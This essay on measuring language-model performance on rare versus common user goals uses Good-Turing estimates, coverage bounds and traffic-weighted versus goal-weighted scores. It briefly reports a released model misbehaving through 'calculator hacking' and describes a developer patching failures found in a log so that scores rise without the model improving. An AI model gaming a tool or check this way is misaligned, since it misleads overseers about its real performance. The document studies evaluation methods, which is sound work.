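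### Success rates in real use

Real conversations would be the best evidence if we knew which ones succeeded. For its January report, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each conversation in a November 2025 sample achieved what the user wanted. Claude rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API exchanges as successful.

The published comparisons are mostly about task difficulty. On Claude.ai, Anthropic found a success rate of 70% for tasks whose prompts needed less than a high school education to understand, and 66% for those that needed a college degree. Through the API, success fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Success declined much less steeply with task length on Claude.ai, perhaps because users can break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way.

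Models sometimes do worse on common uses. Coding accounts for about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, but a large group of software requests had a below-average success rate of 61%, compared with 78% for a group of requests for help with everyday personal tasks. If rare goals are more like those personal tasks than like software projects, a model could do better on rare goals than on common ones.

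Anthropic released data from the report, so researchers may be able to plot success against how often each task appears. The plot would lack the rarest tasks, however, because Anthropic removes any group with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. Its narrower clusters of requests need at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a task must account for about one conversation in 67,000 to reach the 15-conversation minimum.

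Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest available. Chang and colleagues' newest models date from 2025, SteerEval used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the conversations in Anthropic's January report predate Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may have smaller gaps, but we can't assume so, because the newer models in Chang and colleagues' tests still had large side effects even though they were better at judging the size of a change.

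### Other reasons for a gap

Difficulty alone could make rare goals look worse. Take the API success rates of 60% for short tasks and 45% for long ones, and suppose that long tasks make up 20% of requests with common goals but 60% of requests with rare goals. The success rates would then be

common goals: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%
rare goals: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%

This is a gap of six percentage points, even though rarity has no effect among tasks of the same length. A score based on common goals would still be too high because of the gap. Training the model on more examples of rare goals might not help, but making it better at long tasks would.

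Grading errors can also create an apparent gap. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of both common and rare goals, but the grader's only error is to reject 10% of good answers on rare goals. The measured success rate for rare goals will be 72%, eight points too low. If the grader makes errors equally often on all goals, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one. For example, if it rejects 10% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones, a true gap of 20 points will be measured as 16.

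Chang and colleagues' formulas can also give scores that readers would disagree with. When the trained 8B model had to make a news story much more informal, it padded the text with filler words such as "like" and "totally". This lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the measured reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to 12.6. By the formula, that is a serious side effect. Many readers would find the new version irritating, but they probably wouldn't find it almost three grades harder to read.

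Unusual requests may also be vaguer, because people have less practice at describing them. Chang and colleagues found that better prompts helped with only part of the problem. With more detailed instructions and no order to leave everything else alone, the 8B model's median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe whatever the prompt. The model could still do better with the same prompt. When the team took the best of four attempts, the model's median steering error was 0.404, lower than any model achieved with a single attempt.

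In its March report, Anthropic found that experienced users, who had signed up at least six months earlier, had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users, and about three points higher on the same task. Both gaps are close to the four-point difference between the simplest prompts and college-level ones. If experienced users bring more of the rare tasks, their skill could hide a weakness in the model. But people for whom Claude worked badly may have left before reaching six months, which would make experience look more helpful than it is.

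The hardest problem is that users choose what to ask. A goal can be rare in a log because users stopped asking for help with it after the model failed, in which case the failures caused the rarity rather than resulted from it.

The requests that remain may also be the easy ones. Say a model succeeds 80% of the time on the easy version of a rare task and 40% of the time on the hard version. If people want both equally often, the true success rate is 60%. But if they request the hard version only a quarter as often as the easy one, the success rate in the log will be 72%.

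There are signs that people do choose this way. In Anthropic's June survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic reports that many respondents named judgement and management as things AI lacks. People who believe this have reason not to ask Claude for help with such tasks, whether or not it would fail at them.

Many tasks are probably rare for reasons unrelated to how well models do them. Wan and colleagues simulated how workers would use a chatbot, and found that Claude usage was low for 79% of the tasks where they predicted substantial time savings. Privacy rules and software that the chatbot can't access were among the main obstacles to saving more time. A language model played the workers, so the predictions are weak evidence about any particular task. Still, they make it risky to infer from a low count that a model does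 a task badly.

### A study that could separate the causes

A researcher could test premise 4 directly by drawing goals from a large log, dividing them into common and rare, and giving models the same number of requests from each group. Because the researcher assigns the requests, users can't raise the models' scores by dropping the hard ones during the comparison. The sample would still lack goals that people stopped bringing before the log began, so the researcher would have to get some of those from interviews or a constructed goal-space.

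The study would need a lot of goals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 70% to 65%, with the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

goals, if each goal contributes one graded request. Grading 1,370 requests for the same ten goals would not be a substitute, because those ten might happen to be unusually easy or hard.

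To find the cause of a gap, the researcher could have skilled people do a sample of the tasks, and record how long they took and how often they succeeded. If models do worse on rare goals than on common ones that are equally hard for people, difficulty for people can't be the whole explanation. The test of premise 4 shouldn't match goals by difficulty, because that would remove a gap that affects the score.

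Several people should write prompts for each goal, and someone else should check that the prompts are clear. Human graders who don't know which goals are rare could review some of the automatic grades in each group. If the automatic grader makes more mistakes on rare goals, the researcher can correct for the difference.

For unusual combinations, the researcher should also test the parts separately. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at making a text more formal and 90% at making it shorter. If the two kinds of failure are independent, it should do both correctly 81% of the time. A success rate of 65% on the combined request would mean that combining the changes causes a problem of its own. If human editors have a similar shortfall, the two changes probably conflict. If they don't, the model has more likely learned something that causes the problem, such as a habit of making formal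 texts longer.

An experiment would be the strongest test of whether models do worse on rare goals because they lack training examples. A developer could take an open model and a few hundred rare goals, choose half of them at random, and train the model on extra examples of those. If success improves much more on the chosen half than on the rest, a lack of examples was at least part of the problem. If both halves improve equally, as might happen when training corrects a bad habit that affects many goals, the developer wouldn't need to collect examples of every rare goal.

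## What a coverage gap means for a model's score

A model's average on a random sample of requests is an unbiased estimate of its average over all requests as they arrive (its traffic-weighted score), no matter how many goals the sample lacks. The last step of the argument about misleading scores is therefore wrong for random samples, because an estimate of what is unseen doesn't show how far the score can mislead.

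Suppose a goal accounts for a share p of requests, and the model's average grade on requests with that goal is s. The traffic-weighted score is

Σ ps

where the sum is over all goals, seen and unseen. A randomly drawn request has each goal with probability p, so its expected grade is also Σps, and so is the expected average of 1,000 such grades. Election polls work the same way. A poll of 1,000 voters leaves out nearly everyone, but the people it leaves out had the same chance of being picked as the people it includes.

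Say we grade a model on the made-up log of 1,000 requests, and it averages 0.70 on the 250 singletons and 0.85 on the other 750 requests. If the 150 goals that appear more than once also average 0.85 when each counts once, we get:

| Average over... | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| all requests | 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.81 |
| the 400 goals in the log, each counted once | (250 × 0.70 + 150 × 0.85) / 400 | 0.76 |

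If each grade is pass or fail, the standard error of the 0.81 is about 1.2 percentage points. It would be the same if the unseen share were 60% instead of 25%.

### Claims about goals

A coverage gap does matter for a goal-weighted score, which is the model's average with every goal counted equally. The 0.76 leaves out the unseen goals, which number at least 521 by the Chao1 estimate. If those also averaged 0.70, the goal-weighted score would be 0.72.

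But suppose that another million goals together make up 0.1% of requests, and the model fails at all of them. This would lower the traffic-weighted score by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it would bring the goal-weighted score almost to zero. We would expect only one request in the log to have one of these goals, so we couldn't tell from the log whether they exist.

It's also hard to tell how well the model does on a particular goal, even one in the log. Suppose the model has exactly a 70% chance of success on every singleton goal. It will fail about 75 of the 250 by chance, and those will look like its worst goals even though they are no harder than the rest. To find out which goals the model really can't do, someone would have to write and grade several more requests for each one it failed, which isn't possible for unseen goals.

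### Bounds for a selected set

The unseen share is most useful when a builder has chosen the prompts in a way that kept some goals out. Let u be the share of requests with goals that are missing from the set, a the model's score on requests with the goals in it, and x its score on the missing ones. Then

overall score = (1 − u)a + ux

*Blind-Spot Mass* derives the same split for a classifier's accuracy. With 25% unseen and a score of 0.80 on the seen goals, the overall score is 0.60 + 0.25x, where x is the unknown score on the unseen goals. Since x must be between 0 and 1, the overall score lies between 0.60 and 0.85.

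The range extends further below the model's score than above it because a high score has more room to fall than to rise. If we also assume that the model does no better on unseen goals than on seen ones, the range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.80. Allowing for sampling error in the unseen share, u, widens the original range. If the 95% interval for u runs from 21.2% to 28.8%, that range becomes 0.57 to 0.86.

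We can use the same formula to check whether a gap could change which of two models is better. If model A scores 0.80 on the seen goals and model B scores 0.75, B is better overall only if it beats A on the unseen goals by more than

0.05 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 0.15

That is possible, but it would be a large reversal. Wan and colleagues found that models ranked similarly on work activities common in public logs and on those that seemed to be missing.

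These calculations assume that a is the score on ordinary requests with the seen goals, which might not be true. WildBench dropped tasks that three models rated easy, so its prompts may be harder than typical user requests with the same goal. And if a set has one prompt per goal, its plain average gives rare goals too much weight.

A builder who knows how prompts were selected can correct for the selection by weighting each prompt by its probability of appearing in real traffic divided by its probability of getting into the set. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for tests that deliberately oversample some tasks. Suppose hard requests are 20% of traffic but half of the set. Each hard prompt then gets a weight of 0.4 and each easy one 1.6. A model that scores 0.60 on hard prompts and 0.90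 on easy ones has a plain average of 0.75 but a traffic-weighted score of 0.84.

Weighting cannot correct for requests that had no chance of selection. A simple precaution is to draw at least a tenth of the prompts at random from the traffic, which gives every request some chance of selection and keeps every weight at or below 10.

### Estimating the score on unseen goals

With a random sample, we can estimate x instead of just bounding it. Hsu's leave-one-out argument for the Good-Turing estimate still works if we sum the grades of the held-out requests that look new instead of counting those requests.

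A goal with share p is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and when it is, its one request has an expected grade of s. If Y is the sum of the grades on all singletons, then

E[Y/n] = Σ ps(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is also the expected contribution of unseen goals to the traffic-weighted score, for a log of n − 1 requests. Dividing Y/n by the estimated unseen share, f1/n, gives Y/f1, the average grade on the singletons. So the estimated score on requests with unseen goals is 0.70. By the same reasoning, the estimated score on future requests with seen goals is 0.85, the average grade on the 750 requests whose goals appear more than once.

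We therefore shouldn't use the overall average of 0.81 as the score on seen goals in the formula for a selected set. The singletons, which stand in for the unseen goals, have already lowered that average, so the formula would count the effect of the unseen goals twice.

The standard error for 250 pass-or-fail grades averaging 0.70 is 2.9 percentage points. The true error is slightly larger because chance also affects which goals remain unseen. A 95% interval would therefore be roughly 0.64 to 0.76. With only ten singletons, the estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use.

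The closest published result is by Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*. They prove that holding out one data point at a time works for any score between 0 and 1, as long as removing one point hardly changes the quantity being estimated. If each data point is a request with its goal and grade, their theorem limits the average squared error of Y/n to 3.5/n.

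The estimate for failures is the number of failed singletons divided by n. The model failed 75 singletons, so about 7.5% of future requests should have an unseen goal and get a bad answer. The theorem allows a typical error of up to 6 percentage points at 1,000 requests, which is too loose to help much here, but the actual error would be about one point.

Like Good-Turing, the estimate requires independent requests, a stable mix of goals and correct labels. Wrong labels can hide a weakness. If 50 of the 250 singletons are mislabeled requests for common goals and average 0.85, the other 200 average only 0.66.

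A new condition is that nobody has tuned the model on the log. If the developer patches every failure in the log, and each patch fixes only the goal it was written for, the score on the log rises to 1.00 but the model is no better at unseen goals. For systems like this, Feldman and colleagues recommend counting the singletons that the unpatched model failed, which again gives 7.5%.

Even that estimate can be wrong if the developer trained the unpatched model on the same log. In an artificial example, a system fails only on items that appear exactly once in its training sample. Once patched, it makes no errors, yet its estimated error rate is about 37%.

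The 0.70 is an average over requests, so it gives more weight to the more common unseen goals. An older use of singletons shows why this matters. In *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, Chung, Mortensen and colleagues (2015) estimated how many people work in the US technology industry from a list of companies collected from crowd workers. Big companies are better known, so the missing ones are probably small, and the average size of the listed companies is a poor guide to theirs. One of their methods instead uses the average size of companies that came up only once, since a company like Google would soon come up again.

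That is an improvement, but Chung and colleagues need to count every missing company once. Companies that came up once are still better known, on average, than those that never came up, so they are probably bigger. Likewise, if a model gets steadily worse as goals get rarer, 0.70 is too high for the average unseen goal, even though it's right for the average request with an unseen goal.

### The first failure

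Software testers have used Good-Turing to decide when a program that hasn't failed yet is safe enough to release. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) tested an image-processing library with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. The species here are the paths that inputs take through the program's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library hadn't crashed, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million.

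Böhme treats a path that ends in a crash as a different species from the same path without a crash. Since nothing has crashed so far, any crash would be a new species. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't be higher than the chance that it produces a new species.

If the inputs were independent, we could get a much tighter limit without counting paths. With no crashes in n tries, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a crash per try is about 3/n, which is 0.05 in a million after 12 hours. But this fuzzer steers towards inputs that resemble its earlier discoveries. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that this makes the chance of finding a particular error rise over time, so neither figure is a guaranteed limit.

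The bound on unseen goals doesn't limit how often a chatbot fails, because a model that succeeds at a goal once may fail at it the next time. If 1% of requests have unseen goals and the model gives good answers to 95% of the others, it will fail on at least 0.99 × 5%, or about 5%, of all requests.

The bound requires that failures count as separate species and that none have occurred so far (Böhme 2018, *Assurance in Software Testing*). We could meet the first condition by counting "shorten a text, successfully" and "shorten a text, unsuccessfully" as different species. The second is harder to meet, because a model fails something in almost any evaluation set, and its next failure may then belong to a species already seen.

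Li and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating only the chance of a new type of failure, assuming that developers can fix or prepare for the types they already know about. They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model found the failures, and software grouped them into 538 types. The chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure started at about 15% and fell below 10% within 3,000 sessions.

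Their method also lets developers check the estimate as often as they like. An ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size chosen in advance, so someone who recalculates it every day and stops at the first good result is too likely to stop early. Li and colleagues imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some threshold, such as 10%. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 5% after every session without a new type of failure and shrinks by 45% after every session with one. At these odds, the gambler can't expect to profit if the true chance is 10% or more. If the money reaches 20 times the original stake, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. This takes 62 sessions if none of them reveals a new type of failure, and more if some do.

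### Whether every goal should count equally

Chang and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant to measure steerability should count all goals equally. If goals are weighted by traffic instead, a model can score very well by handling a few popular requests well, and hardly anyone would notice that it can't make a text more formal but shorter. Equal weights make that failure count as much as any other. They also suit a developer who wants to know what the model can do, regardless of what people currently ask for.

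The main objection to the goal-weighted score is that it depends on how we divide up the goals. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on editing and 0.60 on poems. If we count these as two goals, the goal-weighted score is 0.75. If we split editing into nine narrower goals, each scoring 0.90, it rises to 0.87, although neither the model nor its users have changed. The traffic-weighted score stays the same however we split the goals.

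Chang and colleagues avoid counting goals by sampling evenly from a space of text attributes, but an even spread depends on how each attribute is scaled. Their length attribute runs from 78 to 1,509 words. If we spread targets evenly by number of words, half are longer than about 794 words. If we spread them evenly by ratio, so that 100 to 200 words counts as the same distance as 500 to 1,000, half are longer than about 343 words. A model that struggles with long texts would score better on the second test. Chang and colleagues do describe their choice of attributes as illustrative, and their general formula allows any mix of goals.

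The case for traffic weights is that they describe what will happen to users, and we can check them against what does happen. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran such a check at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random conversations with an existing model, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After release, they compared these predicted rates with the rates in real traffic.

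Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The team also tried to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions based on random conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. This is good evidence against using selected prompts to forecast average behaviour.

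The forecasts weren't always good. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, mainly because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from an unrepresentative mix of conversations. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues still think developers need stress tests for rare and serious risks.

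A more basic problem with traffic weights is that people may stop making the requests a model handles badly. The model's traffic-weighted score then rises even though it hasn't improved. Equal weights prevent this as long as the abandoned goals stay on the list.

Neither kind of weight reflects how much a failure matters. *Blind-Spot Mass* suggests multiplying each situation's share of traffic by a measure of its consequences, so that a wrong drug dose could count for more than a badly written poem. This is sensible for risks someone has thought of, but it can't make an estimate of unseen harm reliable. A failure that happens once in ten million requests and costs ten million dollars has an average cost of one dollar per request, yet a log of a million requests has a 90% chance of not containing it. Li and colleagues accept that if a single failure can be arbitrarily bad, no method based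 on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures.

For most evaluation sets, I think it is best to report the traffic-weighted score first and then break it down by how often goals appear. In the made-up log, the score is 0.81 overall, 0.70 for singletons and 0.85 for the rest. The overall score is useful for deciding whether to offer the model to customers, but someone with an unusual request should pay more attention to the singleton score.
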